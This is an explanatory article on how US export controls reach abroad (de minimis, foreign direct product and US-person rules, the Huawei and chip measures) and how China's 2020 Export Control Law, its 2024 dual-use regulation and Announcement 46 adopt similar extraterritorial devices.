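# China's extraterritorial export controls and their American model

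## How export controls reach beyond a country's borders

An export control is a rule under which a government forbids, or requires permission for, the transfer of certain goods or technology to foreigners. Ordinarily it applies at the border, and officials decide whether a firm inside the country may ship something out. An extraterritorial export control covers transfers outside the state's territory, such as a sale by a German company to a buyer in Vietnam. The German company may have no office in the regulating state and may never have dealt with its officials. Its link to that state is usually something in the product or the way the product was made.

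The United States developed the main legal devices for applying export controls abroad, and since 2020 China has built controls that use several of them. China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) licenses exports of dual-use items, which are goods, technology or services with both civilian and military uses. Its American counterpart is the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

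### Lists, licences and checks

An export licence is a government's permission for a particular transfer or set of transfers. To find out whether they need one, American exporters start with the Commerce Control List, a list of controlled items. Each entry describes an item, often by its technical performance, and gives it a classification number. The exporter then checks whether an item with that number needs a licence for the destination country. Goods that fall under American export regulations but are not on the list are labelled EAR99, and most of them can be exported without a licence.

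Export controls can also depend on who the buyer is. A restricted-party list names foreign companies and people to whom controlled exports are barred or limited, and the American one is the Entity List. *De minimis Regulation*, a short guide from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes a listing as a bar on all US-origin items subject to US export regulations, with most licence exceptions limited as well. A listing can therefore stop the sale of ordinary goods that the same seller could ship freely to an unlisted company.

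An export licence often depends on what the buyer has promised to do with the goods. Governments use end-use checks to verify that promise, either before granting the licence or after delivery. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises American officials to carry out both kinds of check abroad. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the current text on what the American rules cover, officials working in a foreign country act consistently with its laws "to the extent possible".

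Reexport means sending an item that originated in one country from a second country to a third. The American definition also covers some disclosures. If an engineer in a Dutch laboratory shows controlled American source code to an Indian colleague, the law treats that as a reexport to India, with exceptions for some regular employees. A separate term, in-country transfer, covers a change of user or use within one foreign country, so a machine can need new permission even if it stays in that country.

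### American goods, and foreign goods with American parts

The simplest American method is to keep controlling goods after they leave the country. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover all items of US origin "wherever located", so a pump that an American factory sold to a French one is still subject to American rules when the French factory resells it.

An item that is subject to the EAR falls under US jurisdiction, but transferring it does not necessarily require a licence. That depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the use. The United States can therefore claim very wide authority over a product while requiring licences for fairly few transfers. Much of the confusion about these rules comes from treating jurisdiction and licensing as the same thing.

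Parts are harder. If a Japanese machine contains American components, at what point does the machine become an American concern? The de minimis rule answers with a percentage. It brings a foreign-made product under US controls once controlled US content passes a set share of the product's value:

share = (value of controlled US content ÷ value of the finished product) × 100

Both values are fair market prices, the first in the market where the manufacturer builds the product and the second in the market where the manufacturer sells it. The general threshold is 25%, but it drops to 10% for embargoed destinations. In August 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Country Groups* listed Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria as embargoed. A product exactly at the threshold stays outside the controls, though some products have no threshold.

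Take a machine that sells for $1,000,000 and contains $200,000 of controlled US content, which makes the share 20%.

| Which rule applies | US controls cover the machine if the share is | Result at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| General threshold | above 25% | Not covered |
| Embargoed destinations | above 10% | Covered |
| Items with no minimum | above zero | Covered |

The de minimis rule alone would not require the manufacturer to ask BIS before selling this machine to China. To sell it to North Korea on the same terms, the manufacturer would first have to remove at least $100,000 of the American content, and slightly more if it did not replace the parts, since removing them would also lower the machine's value.

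The chip controls fall under the third row. There is no minimum for certain chipmaking machines that contain a US-origin integrated circuit and are bound for China or another country under an American arms embargo. A controller chip worth a few dollars is enough to bring such a machine under American controls, unless an exclusion applies. There is also no minimum for foreign encryption technology that incorporates controlled American encryption technology, or for foreign products with certain American military parts when the destination is under an arms embargo.

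One of these provisions contains an incentive for allies. It sets no minimum for a class of lithography equipment, the machines that project circuit patterns onto silicon, when a buyer will use it to make advanced chips. But the provision does not apply if the country that first exported the equipment has put it on its own control list. According to a footnote, Japan did so in July 2023 and the Netherlands in September 2024.

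Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *De minimis Rules Guidelines*, US content counts as "controlled" only if it would itself need a licence for the product's final destination. If just $80,000 of the American parts in the example needed a licence for the country in question, the US share would be 8% and the machine would fall below even the lower threshold. The same machine can therefore have a different US share for each destination. For certain sanctioned countries, EAR99 parts also count, including ordinary fasteners and cables. An embargo therefore lowers the threshold and can also raise the US share.

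Manufacturers do this calculation themselves and keep the records. For technology, but not for physical goods, a company must first file a report with BIS and wait thirty days for objections.

The Entity List does not affect which parts count as controlled, so the US percentage is the same whether or not the buyer is blacklisted. The percentage also excludes American technology used to design or produce a product, unless that technology is physically in the product. A foreign chip plant full of American equipment can therefore make chips with a US share of zero.

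### Foreign goods made with American technology

The foreign direct product rule closes that second gap. It brings a foreign-made product under a state's controls, regardless of value, because the maker used that state's technology, software or equipment.

In the American version, a product qualifies if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if the plant that made it, or a "major component" of that plant, is itself the direct product of such technology. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment.

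Under the plant branch of the rule, American export controls can apply to chips from a foreign factory that has a local owner and local staff and puts no American parts in its products. If one tester on the production line embodies American technology of a listed kind, every chip that depends on that tester is potentially covered. A tester built outside the United States to American designs also counts.

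A product that meets the first test of the US foreign direct product rule is only potentially covered, because each version of the rule adds a second test based on where the product is going or who will get it. One version covers military items and another covers satellites and related equipment. Others deal with Iran, Russia and Belarus, supercomputers in China, advanced chips, and the machines that make chips. Some apply only to particular companies, which the US Bureau of Industry and Security marks with numbered footnotes on its Entity List.

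The versions for chipmaking equipment can also cover a foreign machine because it contains a chip from a plant that uses American-derived equipment. Almost any modern machine tool contains chips, and its manufacturer may not know which factory made each one. The initial claim of jurisdiction is therefore about as broad as one based on technology can be, although the exclusions and destination tests narrow it considerably.

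A distributor in a third country would often have to ask its supplier whether the rules cover an item. BIS publishes a model certificate in which a supplier confirms that an item would fall under one or more of the rules if it went to certain places or buyers. The certificate is voluntary, and a company that holds one must still do its own due diligence. BIS can also tell a company that a foreign-made item is subject to the regulations. It may do so orally if it follows up with a written notice within two working days.

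### American people abroad

The last method is to regulate people. An American may need a licence to help deliver or service a product even if it has no American origin, contains too little American content to be controlled, and was not made with American technology.

The long-standing part of this rule concerns weapons. The eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* requires Americans to get a licence before supporting nuclear explosives, missiles in certain countries, or chemical and biological weapons. They also need one to support military intelligence in listed countries, including China and Russia. "Support" includes shipping goods between two foreign countries and performing any contract, service or employment that the person knows may assist one of these uses.

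The Bureau of Industry and Security has since extended its controls on Americans to chipmaking. Americans now need a licence to ship or service items not covered by the Export Administration Regulations if the items are for chip production at a Chinese-owned plant that makes advanced chips. They need a licence to ship the most sensitive chipmaking machines whatever the buyer's purpose. Most applications face a presumption of denial.

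The exclusions show that BIS was targeting Americans who work for Chinese firms. BIS exempts clerical work, as well as individual Americans who work for a company headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries, unless a Chinese firm owns a majority of it. An American engineer can therefore keep working for an allied toolmaker but needs permission to keep working for a Chinese chipmaker.

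The EAR also provides, in two sentences, that complying with American rules does not relieve anyone of the duty to comply with foreign law, or vice versa. This was close to boilerplate while few other states claimed similar reach beyond their borders.

### From Huawei to a whole industry

The older foreign direct product rule was fairly narrow. It applied to a product only if the American technology used to make it was sensitive, the product itself was under national-security controls, and the destination was on a list of countries of concern.

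In May 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied the rule to Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and phones, and in August it widened the restriction. The licence requirement in footnote 1 to the Entity List dates from the August rule, according to BIS's *Foreign Direct Product Rules*. Early in 2022, Global Compliance News' *BIS Issues Final Rule to Clarify, Reorganize and Correct* (2022) still described it as aimed at Huawei entities. The current version does not require the foreign product to be sensitive in itself. It covers anything made with the specified American chip, computer or telecoms technology if the supplier knows that a footnote 1 company is a party to the deal, or that the item will go into something such a company makes, buys or orders. A foreign chip factory that wanted to keep using American equipment therefore needed a US licence to supply Huawei.

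This was the template for later versions of the foreign direct product rule. In February 2022 BIS gathered the scattered versions into one section of the regulations without changing their substance. Later that month, less than a day after Russian forces crossed into Ukraine, it explained new versions for Russia and Belarus. The Export Compliance Training Institute's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule* also traces the 2022 version for Chinese organisations in advanced computing to the "playbook" that BIS had written for Huawei.

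In October 2022 BIS applied the method to advanced chips for China as a whole. It required licenses to export certain high-end chips to any buyer there, backed this with direct product rules for chips and supercomputers, and limited the help Americans could give Chinese chip plants. The aim was to restrict China's ability both to buy such chips and to make them. Much of the later rule-making concerns chipmaking machines because the controls also target manufacturing.

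BIS has amended the package repeatedly since, though not always in the same direction. In October 2023 it kept the China-wide licensing and added products and countries, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023). In December 2024 BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) introduced the two versions of the rule for chipmaking equipment. In January 2025 its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) put new checks on foundries, which make chips to other firms' designs, and on the companies that package and test the chips. BIS now presumes that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless the factory can show otherwise.

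In January 2025 BIS also issued the AI Diffusion Rule, the most ambitious of these rules. It would have created a worldwide tiered licensing system for advanced chips and controlled the weights of some AI models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally withdrew most of it in November 2026, in the same measure that restricts remote access to chips in foreign data centres. That measure kept a licence exception for advanced-chip manufacturing and, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out, the worldwide scope of the direct product rule for advanced chips. Before the Diffusion Rule, that scope depended on a list of destinations. A qualifying foreign-made chip is now subject to the EAR wherever it is going, even if many destinations need no licence.

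The United States has also loosened some controls. In November 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security suspended its Affiliates Rule, issued that September, which extended restrictions on listed companies to firms in which they own 50% or more. In January, the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chip sales to China from presumed denial to case-by-case review. The Huawei rule remains in place as footnote 1.

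### Where the leverage comes from

These controls would have little effect if foreign firms could easily do without American inputs. The American position in chips rests far more on design and production equipment than on the location of factories. Companies such as Nvidia design the leading AI processors, and American firms supply machines and design software that advanced plants elsewhere would struggle to replace. Because one essential machine is enough to trigger the direct product rule, the United States only needs to be hard to avoid at a few steps of production. The terms of the January 2026 change suggest that demand for the chips is still strong. Under the Federal Register text, a company selling Nvidia's H200 or its equivalents to China must certify that there is enough supply in the United States and that making the chips for China will not take foundry capacity away from American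 customers. American leverage is limited because Japan and the Netherlands make equally important equipment, which is presumably why the lithography provision defers to their controls. Every restriction also gives Chinese firms another reason to build substitutes.

China's strength is in rare earths, seventeen metallic elements, some of which are needed for strong magnets and for materials used in chipmaking. In 2025 its mines produced 270,000 tonnes, measured as rare-earth oxide, against 51,000 in the United States, 29,000 in Australia and 22,000 in Burma, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Rare Earth Elements and U.S. Supply Chains*. Light Metal Age gives a world total of 390,000 tonnes, which makes China's share about 69%. Geology explains only part of that share, since China has roughly half of known reserves, and Brazil, with 21 million tonnes in the ground, mined about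 2,000. The industry that turns ore into separate, pure elements and then into magnets is harder to copy than the mining. Company output gives a rough idea of the gap. S&P Global (2026) puts China Northern Rare Earth at about 95,000 tonnes of oxides in 2025 and Australia's Lynas at about 12,000. The American miner MP Materials produced some 51,000 tonnes of concentrate, which still has to be separated. Buying from a third country does not always avoid dependence on China. The U.S. Geological Survey's *Rare Earths* (2026) notes that compounds and metals the United States imports from Estonia, Japan and Malaysia derive from material produced in Australia, China and elsewhere. Thailand has a magnet industry, but Mining Technology describes its processing sector as relying mainly on imports from China. In 2023 Beijing banned the export of its processing and refining technology, which slows others'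 efforts to catch up. In 2025 it announced export controls on seven of the elements, including dysprosium and terbium, which help magnets keep their strength in heat.

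## The 2020 Export Control Law and the 2024 regulation on dual-use items

Before 2020, China had separate export control regulations for nuclear goods, missiles, chemicals, biological agents and arms. *The 2020 Chinese export control law* (Köstner and Nonn, 2021) describes that system as fragmented but fairly complete, with its few gaps in dual-use goods for conventional weapons. The Export Control Law brought these controls under one statute. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, passed it on 17 October 2020, and it took effect on 1 December. *China publishes Export Control Law and establishes a unified export control regime* (Freshfields, October 2020) notes that several of the law's mechanisms resemble American ones.

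The older regulations dealt mainly with weapons proliferation. China Kennisnetwerk (2026), a Dutch research network on China, treats the 2020 law as the turning point, and sees deterrence and coercion in economic conflict as the main purpose of the system China has built since. The law's drafting gives this view some support. The second draft, which the legislature published in mid-2020 as *出口管制法（草案二次审议稿）征求意见* (2020), required exporters to get a licence even for unlisted goods that might endanger "national security". The drafters changed this to "national security or interest" in the final text, and made the same addition to the grounds for blacklisting a foreign company. A national interest can be purely commercial, so the change gave officials much more discretion.

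### Supply to foreigners, wherever it happens

Article 2 defines "export" more broadly than sending something out of the country. In the bilingual text at China Justice Observer's *Export Control Law of China (2020)* (2020), it covers the transfer of controlled items from China to overseas, and also their provision by Chinese citizens, companies and other organisations to foreign people and organisations, without limiting where that happens. Delivery to a foreigner inside China therefore counts, according to Rödl & Partner's *China adopts new export control law* (2020). Canada's Trade Commissioner Service, in *Understanding China's export control law*, reads the article as covering such transfers wherever they occur, including abroad.

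The wider definition matters most for technology, which people can share in conversation. JETRO's *｢両用品目輸出管理条例（意見募集稿）｣の概要* (2022), a guide from Japan's trade promotion agency, describes a Japanese company that sends its own engineers to develop controlled technology at a joint venture in China. The joint venture is a Chinese legal person and the engineers are foreigners, so it may be exporting when it shares technology with them, even on its own premises. An official Chinese compliance guide also lists hiring foreign staff for research on controlled technology as a risk companies should assess.

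The American rules also treat some disclosures to foreigners as exports, but they include definitions and exceptions that Article 2 lacks. In April 2022 the Chinese firm Global Law Office still could not tell whether the provision matched the American concept, whether it applied to goods as well as technology, or whether foreign employees of foreign-owned companies had any exemption. The Japanese trade-control body CISTEC collected its comments with those of other firms in *中国輸出管理法に係る《両用品目（デュアルユース品目）輸出管理条例（意見募集稿）》の焦点に関する各法律事務所による解説ぶり* (2022). The 2024 regulation repeats the provision almost word for word and leaves these questions open.

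There was also a dispute about who counts as a Chinese legal person. If ownership decides it, every foreign subsidiary of a Chinese group is a Chinese exporter, and a factory in Hungary with a Shenzhen parent needs Beijing's permission to sell controlled items to a buyer in Hungary. Köstner and Nonn found a similar reading in a post by the law firm Allen & Overy and thought it unlikely. They read the article as covering companies with a registered seat in China. That is the more natural reading of "legal person of the People's Republic of China", since a Hungarian company gets its legal personality from Hungarian law.

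### What the foreign buyer promises

Articles 15 to 18 deal with the foreign end user, the last recipient of the goods. Suppose a German motor manufacturer buys controlled magnet material from a Chinese supplier. Under Article 15, the supplier must give the Chinese authorities a document stating who will use the material and for what. The German company or a German government agency must issue this document. Under Article 16, the German company promises not to change the use or pass the material to a third party without the Chinese authorities' consent. An importer who finds that the user or use may change must report it immediately. Article 17 lets the authorities assess and inspect end users and end uses.

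This extraterritorial control is fairly mild because it depends on the buyer's own promise, which binds only the buyer. If the German company sells some of the material to a Vietnamese company, it breaks its promise to China. The Vietnamese company made no such promise, so any duty it has must come from another article.

Article 18 creates a restricted-party list for importers and end users. The authorities can list a company for violating the end-use rules, for using controlled items for terrorism, or because it "may endanger" national security or interest, which requires no violation. They may then ban or restrict trade with it in controlled items, or order exporters to stop supplying it. An exporter who deals with a listed company in violation of the law faces a fine of ten to twenty times the illegal turnover, once that turnover reaches 500,000 yuan (about $74,000 at the April 2026 exchange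 rate). That is twice the rate for exporting without a licence. The fine falls on the exporter, whom Chinese officials can usually find, while the foreign company loses its supply.

Köstner and Nonn could not tell from the law whether a listing barred all trade with the company or only trade in controlled goods. The 2024 regulation mostly resolved this. In the translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2026), the ban in Article 29 covers "the relevant dual-use items". A Chinese listing is therefore narrower than an American one, which also stops ordinary goods, although Article 29 also allows "other necessary measures". The regulation also made it easier to list companies, because MOFCOM can now add one that endangers national security and interests if another Chinese department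 has already restricted dealings with it.

The regulation also created a watchlist for importers and end users who do not cooperate with checks or do not supply documents in time. A Chinese exporter can still sell to them, but has to apply for a separate licence each time and submit a risk assessment.

### Foreign liability and an undefined word

Article 44 is the law's clearest claim over foreigners. It makes organisations and individuals outside China legally liable if they violate the law's export control provisions and endanger China's security and interests, or obstruct its non-proliferation and other international obligations. The "or" appears in the official English translation, but the Chinese text has only a comma there, so a lawyer could argue that the authorities must show both kinds of harm.

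The law sets out offences and fines for exporters, and a separate schedule for the shippers, banks and online platforms that knowingly help them. Article 44 lists no offences or amounts and refers only to punishment "in accordance with the law". Köstner and Nonn inferred the possible offences from the rest of the statute. Making a false end-use statement would probably qualify, as would breaking the promises in one. They also thought it conceivable that China would penalise a foreign company for importing controlled goods from an exporter who had not obtained a licence.

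Article 44 also creates no duties of its own. A foreign company can be liable under it only for violating another provision of the law. For a company that has made no commitments to China, the obvious candidate is Article 45, which lists the transit, transshipment, through shipment and "re-export" of controlled items, along with exports from bonded zones, where goods are under customs supervision. Article 45 provides that all of these "shall be governed by the relevant provisions of this Law", but it does not define "re-export" or specify the relevant provisions.

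The German company's sale to Vietnam would plainly be a re-export in American usage, but it may not be one under Article 45. Everything else in the article concerns goods that pass through Chinese territory or leave a Chinese customs zone. In that context, "re-export" could just as well mean bringing foreign goods into China and sending them out again, in which case the article would not cover the German sale.

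### What the drafters took out and put back

The law took three years to write, and the first draft had answered this question. MOFCOM opened that draft for comment in June 2017, under the title *中华人民共和国出口管制法（草案征求意见稿）*. Its Article 64 applied the law to controlled items exported from outside China to another country, and to foreign products in which Chinese controlled items made up "a certain proportion" of the value. This was the American de minimis rule without a fixed percentage, which the State Council (China's cabinet) or the Central Military Commission would set. Deloitte's *中国发布出口管制法草案征求意见稿* (2017) warned that companies trading in foreign products with Chinese content might face wider compliance duties.

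The 2017 draft had a separate article on transit and bonded zones, which did not contain the word "re-export". The version submitted to the legislature in December 2019, *中华人民共和国出口管制法(草案)*, omitted the earlier draft's Article 64 and added the word 再出口 ("re-export") to the list of transit operations. Every later version kept the word in that list without defining it.

| Version | Export from one foreign country to another | Foreign products with Chinese content | Liability of foreigners abroad | Measures against other states |
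|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 draft | Covered | Covered above an unset percentage | No article | Yes, for discriminatory controls |
| December 2019 draft | "Re-export", undefined | Not mentioned | No article | No article |
| Mid-2020 draft | "Re-export", undefined | Not mentioned | Article 44 | No article |
| Final law, October 2020 | "Re-export", undefined | Not mentioned | Article 44 | Article 48 |

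Foreign industry had disliked the 2017 clause. CISTEC (2017) complained that it departed from what the international export control regimes had agreed and would be familiar only to people who dealt with American controls. The later drafts do not show whether such complaints led to the deletion.

The deletion supports two opposite conclusions. Köstner and Nonn inferred that, with no minimum in the text, companies had to assume that any share of controlled Chinese content counted. But the 2017 drafters had needed an explicit sentence to bring foreign products under the law, and the final law has no such sentence. It is at least as plausible that the deletion removed the claim over foreign products along with the threshold. It was still sensible for a company's lawyers to act on the cautious reading, since a mistake could cut their client off from its Chinese suppliers.

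Article 9 of the 2017 draft allowed China to take corresponding measures against any country that applied discriminatory export controls to it. The drafters removed this retaliation clause in 2019, and it was still missing in mid-2020. It came back at the third reading in October, when Xinhua's *Draft law on export control emphasizes national security, interests* (2020) reported that China would take countermeasures against countries that abused export controls.

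In the final law this is Article 48. It is now triggered by the "abuse" of export control measures in a way that endangers China's security or interests, but the law does not define abuse. The Chinese text allows China to act 对等, meaning reciprocally or on equal terms, while the official English refers only to "counter measures" according to the circumstances. Reciprocity normally implies some proportion between the injury and the response, so the English version is harsher. Neither version limits China to responding with export controls of its own.

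The law had its second reading at the end of June 2020 and its third in mid-October, according to the timeline in NPC Observer's *Export Control Law of the People's Republic of China*. Article 44 first appeared in the second-reading draft, and therefore after the American rule against Huawei of May 2020. Article 48 first appeared in the third-reading draft, after the wider August rule. Köstner and Nonn consider the law's political background most obvious in Article 48. The dates fit that reading, but they do not prove that either American rule prompted either article.

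### How far lawyers thought the law reached

Law firms generally told their clients that the law had a wide reach. Sheng and Xu (2020), in *China's Export Control Law Formally Enacted*, noted that most penalties fell on exporters, but considered it clear that the law applied to foreigners abroad and that the authorities could investigate them. The German firm Gleiss Lutz warned, in *The new Chinese Export Control Law*, that the law would affect companies whether or not they had a branch in China. Another German firm, Buse, gave the example of an importer in Germany who could be punished for sending controlled Chinese goods to a third country without a licence from the Chinese authorities.

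In that example, Buse's conclusion follows without Article 45 if the importer is also the end user and has signed an Article 16 undertaking, because the onward sale breaks that undertaking. If the importer is a dealer who signed nothing, the conclusion depends on what "re-export" means in Article 45.

Köstner and Nonn considered a case in which a manufacturer in one country builds controlled Chinese components into a product and sells it to a customer in another. In their reading, if the parties know the final customer when the components leave China, that customer can give its end-use statement then, and the second sale needs no further Chinese licence. If the customer is not yet known, the second sale needs a new licence. They allowed an exception for products that are no longer controlled items, such as a purely civilian machine that nobody can take apart to recover the original components.

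This scheme is workable, but the law does not contain it. Köstner and Nonn took their definition of reexport from the 2017 draft, but the drafters had deleted it. Köstner and Nonn added that early administrative practice "seems to adhere" to this definition, but they did not describe a case.

The argument conflated jurisdiction with licensing. Article 44 left little doubt that China claimed authority over foreigners, but it was much less certain whether an ordinary sale between two foreign companies needed a Chinese licence, and a company could not find out by reading the statute. The American rules also distinguish jurisdiction from licensing, but they have lists and destination tables that a company can use to determine whether it needs a licence.

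In April 2022, MOFCOM published a draft regulation on dual-use items that included the word "re-export" but again did not explain it. In *Long-awaited draft implementing rules released pursuant to the new Export Control Law*, Baker McKenzie and its Chinese partner firm took this to mean that MOFCOM had not yet decided whether to control re-exports. Global Law Office found it unclear whether the word had its American meaning and whether it covered foreign products with Chinese content. Ten Japanese business associations asked MOFCOM to clarify the point in *中国輸出管理法に基づく「両用品目輸出管理条例案」に対する共同意見書* (2022).

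The American firm GDLSK read the same draft and concluded, in *China Issues the First Implementing Regulations in Draft Form*, that it contained no reexport controls and no de minimis test. GDLSK suspected that MOFCOM had dropped them because it could not enforce them. This slightly overstates the case, since the draft did include the word "reexport", but GDLSK may well have been right about what a foreign company had to do in 2022.

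### Deadlines and foreign inspectors

Premier Li Qiang signed the final regulation on 30 September 2024. China released it on 19 October, and it took effect on 1 December. It replaced four older regulations on nuclear, missile, biological and chemical dual-use goods, giving MOFCOM a single set of rules for dual-use items. Most of these rules are ordinary licensing procedure.

Article 17 of the 2024 regulation gives MOFCOM 45 working days to decide on an application. The 2017 draft of the Export Control Law set the same limit, the 2019 draft allowed 15 more, and the final law gave only an unspecified "statutory" period. Köstner and Nonn guessed that officials would keep to 45 working days anyway, as the regulation later required.

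A licence decision can take longer than the deadline suggests. The period starts when MOFCOM accepts an application, which may be later than when the exporter submits it, and excludes time that officials spend identifying the item, consulting experts, or visiting the exporter or end user. No deadline applies if the buyer is on the watchlist, or if the export has a significant impact on national security and needs approval from the State Council, alone or with the Central Military Commission. MOFCOM has considerable influence over whether several of these conditions apply. A manufacturer that depends on a Chinese input can therefore allow about nine weeks for a routine licence, but has no date to rely on for a sensitive one.

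Article 38 requires Chinese citizens and organisations to report immediately any foreign government's request for a visit or on-site inspection in China related to export controls. They may not accept such a request, or promise to, without MOFCOM's consent. Accepting or promising to accept without consent carries a fine of up to 500,000 yuan, or between 500,000 and 3 million yuan (about $440,000) in serious cases. In the worst cases, MOFCOM can order a company to suspend operations.

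Lawyers at Beijing Dentons, whose comments CISTEC also collected, traced the equivalent article in the 2022 draft to a MOFCOM notice of 2007. The regulation gives the rule a higher legal rank and now attaches specific fines.

Under Article 38, a Chinese buyer of an American product breaks Chinese law if it admits American officials for an end-use check without MOFCOM's approval, but it may lose the American goods if it refuses them. Commenting on the 2022 draft, CISTEC warned in *中国輸出管理法に基づく「両用品目輸出管理条例案」について* (2022) that companies in China, including foreign-owned ones, could face conflicting demands from the two governments. Baker McKenzie added that it was unclear how to obtain MOFCOM's approval, and the final text gives no procedure either. It does not ban inspections outright, however, so MOFCOM can allow them when that suits China, for example when a Chinese company badly needs the goods.

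Under Article 26 of the regulation, foreign importers and end users are expected to cooperate with MOFCOM's checks abroad, and MOFCOM may put those who do not on its watchlist.

### Article 49

The provision with the widest reach abroad comes second to last. Article 49 applies when people or organisations outside China transfer certain things to specific countries, regions, organisations or individuals that are also outside China. MOFCOM may then require those involved to comply with the regulation. Three classes of goods, technology and services are open to this treatment:

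- dual-use items made abroad that contain, incorporate or are mixed with specific Chinese dual-use items;
- dual-use items made abroad using specific Chinese technology or other Chinese dual-use items;
- specific dual-use items that originated in China.

These correspond roughly to the American de minimis rule, the foreign direct product rule, and the control of American goods wherever they are. Covington's *China Promulgates New Dual-Use Export Control Regulations* (2024) called the framework "not dissimilar" to the American content and production rules. CISTEC put it more strongly in the subtitle of its first report, *中国輸出管理法に基づく「両用品目輸出管理条例」が公布、12/1施行（速報）* (2024), writing that China had introduced reexport controls like those of the United States.

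Article 49 of the 2024 regulation empowers MOFCOM to require Chinese licences from foreign exporters, but does not itself impose that requirement. Until MOFCOM names the items and the destinations or recipients, a foreign company has no obligations under the article. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg therefore told clients in *China to Implement New Dual-Use Export Control Regulations* that foreign exporters "may need" Chinese licences and that the details would come later. MOFCOM first used the article in full in October 2025, with Announcement 61 on rare earths.

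An example shows how the law's treatment of foreign products changed between 2017 and 2024. A German company wants to sell a customer in India a $100,000 dual-use laser containing a controlled Chinese crystal worth $2,000, or 2% of the price. Under the 2017 draft, the company would have needed to comply only if the State Council or the Central Military Commission had set the threshold at 2% or lower. Under the 2020 law, Köstner and Nonn would have advised it to assume that the law applied, while other lawyers would have said that nobody knew whether it did. Since December 2024, Article 49 has applied to such a sale only if MOFCOM has named the crystal and either India or the customer. Article 49 sets no minimum Chinese share, so the small share would then exempt the sale only if MOFCOM had written a minimum above 2% into the particular measure.

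The lack of a minimum threshold is still a common complaint. The main risks for multinational companies listed in the University of Cologne's *China's Export Control of Dual Use Items* (2026) include the lack of clear thresholds for applying the rules abroad and the flexibility of "national security" as a criterion.

Under the regulation, a foreign-made product's Chinese content or Chinese production technology matters only if the product is itself a dual-use item. A sofa with a controlled Chinese alloy in its springs should therefore fall outside the controls. But the regulation defines dual-use items as those with civilian uses that also have military uses or help to increase military potential, and many industrial goods could meet that definition. MOFCOM can narrow the scope by naming products, and foreign companies depend on it to do so.

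Article 49 also weakens the broadest reading of the 2020 law, in which Article 45 already required Chinese licenses for every foreign product containing any controlled Chinese content. If it had, the State Council would have had little need for a new article that lets MOFCOM impose such a requirement case by case. Article 48 of the regulation still lists the undefined term "re-export" with transit and transshipment, and it requires MOFCOM to write the detailed measures together with the customs administration, which works at China's border. This fits the narrower reading, in which "re-export" concerns goods that pass through China, though no official text confirms that reading.

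The regulation also clarifies Hong Kong's position. Köstner and Nonn had concluded from MOFCOM's forms and a conversation with officials in Shanghai that sending controlled goods from the mainland to Hong Kong, Macau or Taiwan counted as an export. CSET's translator agrees, because the Chinese term for "within" the country refers only to the mainland. A later shipment from Hong Kong to a foreign country is not an export under the regulation's basic definition. But because a Hong Kong trading company is also "outside" China under this reading, MOFCOM should be able to regulate that shipment through Article 49, as it could one from Hamburg.

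Penalties for foreigners remain the weakest part of the system. Article 49 lets MOFCOM require foreign operators to follow the "relevant provisions" of the regulation, but the text does not make clear whether those include the fines for exporters. Collecting a fine from a company with no assets in China would also be difficult. MOFCOM's practical sanction is the restricted-party list, which it can use to cut a foreign company off from controlled Chinese goods without a foreign court's help. MOFCOM does not have to prove a violation to list a company that "may endanger" China's interests. The threat is strongest against companies that cannot buy elsewhere.

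## Bans on passing Chinese goods to the United States and Japan

On 3 December 2024, two days after the regulation on dual-use items took effect, MOFCOM published Announcement 46, a very short notice on exports to the United States. Washington had announced new controls on chips and chipmaking equipment the day before, as CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024) points out. The first clause bans exports of any dual-use item to American military users or for military uses. The second ends "in principle" the licensing of American-bound shipments of dual-use goods based on gallium, germanium or antimony, and of superhard materials such as synthetic diamond. It also orders stricter checks on graphite.

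Most of this is an ordinary instruction to Chinese exporters and the officials who license them. An unnumbered sentence under the two clauses extends it to everyone else. In CSET's translation, "[a]ny organization or individual of any country or region" that violates the clauses and "transfers or provides" Chinese-origin dual-use items to American organisations or individuals "shall be held legally responsible".

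RSIS's *From "Apprentice" to Practitioner* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research institute, calls Announcement 46 Beijing's first assertion of extraterritorial jurisdiction under its export controls. Article 44 of the 2020 Export Control Law had already claimed such jurisdiction in general terms, so the announcement is more exactly the first application of that claim to named goods and a named country. On the day the notice came out, CISTEC interpreted it as using the new regulation's power over Chinese-origin goods, one of the three classes of goods covered by the regulation's Article 49. The notice cites only the Export Control Law by name.

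The sentence specifies no offences or amounts, and it does not make liability depend on whether the seller knew where the goods came from or who would use them. It refers to American organisations without limiting where they are, so it is unclear whether a sale to an American company's factory in Mexico counts. The metals clause is also a licensing policy, and a Thai trader with metal already in a Bangkok warehouse has no Chinese export licence to apply for. For graphite, the clause bans nothing and only requires officials to check more closely, so it is difficult to see how a foreign reseller could violate it by selling to a civilian buyer.

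### Following the goods instead of measuring them

Announcement 46 bans passing certain Chinese goods to the United States and sets no percentage threshold. A de minimis rule, by contrast, applies to foreign-made products based on how much controlled content they contain.

Suppose a Thai company buys $10,000 of controlled Chinese antimony metal while the metals clause is in force. If it sells the metal unchanged to a buyer in Texas, the ban applies, as it would to $100 of metal. If it sells the metal to a buyer in Germany, Announcement 46 does not apply. If it uses the metal to make a flame-retardant plastic and sells that to Texas, the plastic is presumably a Thai product and falls outside the ban, even if the antimony makes up a third of its value. A rule based on the share of Chinese content could cover the plastic. Announcement 61, the rare-earth rule of October 2025, had a threshold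 of 0.1% for certain foreign-made products, according to a table by the law firm Pillsbury.

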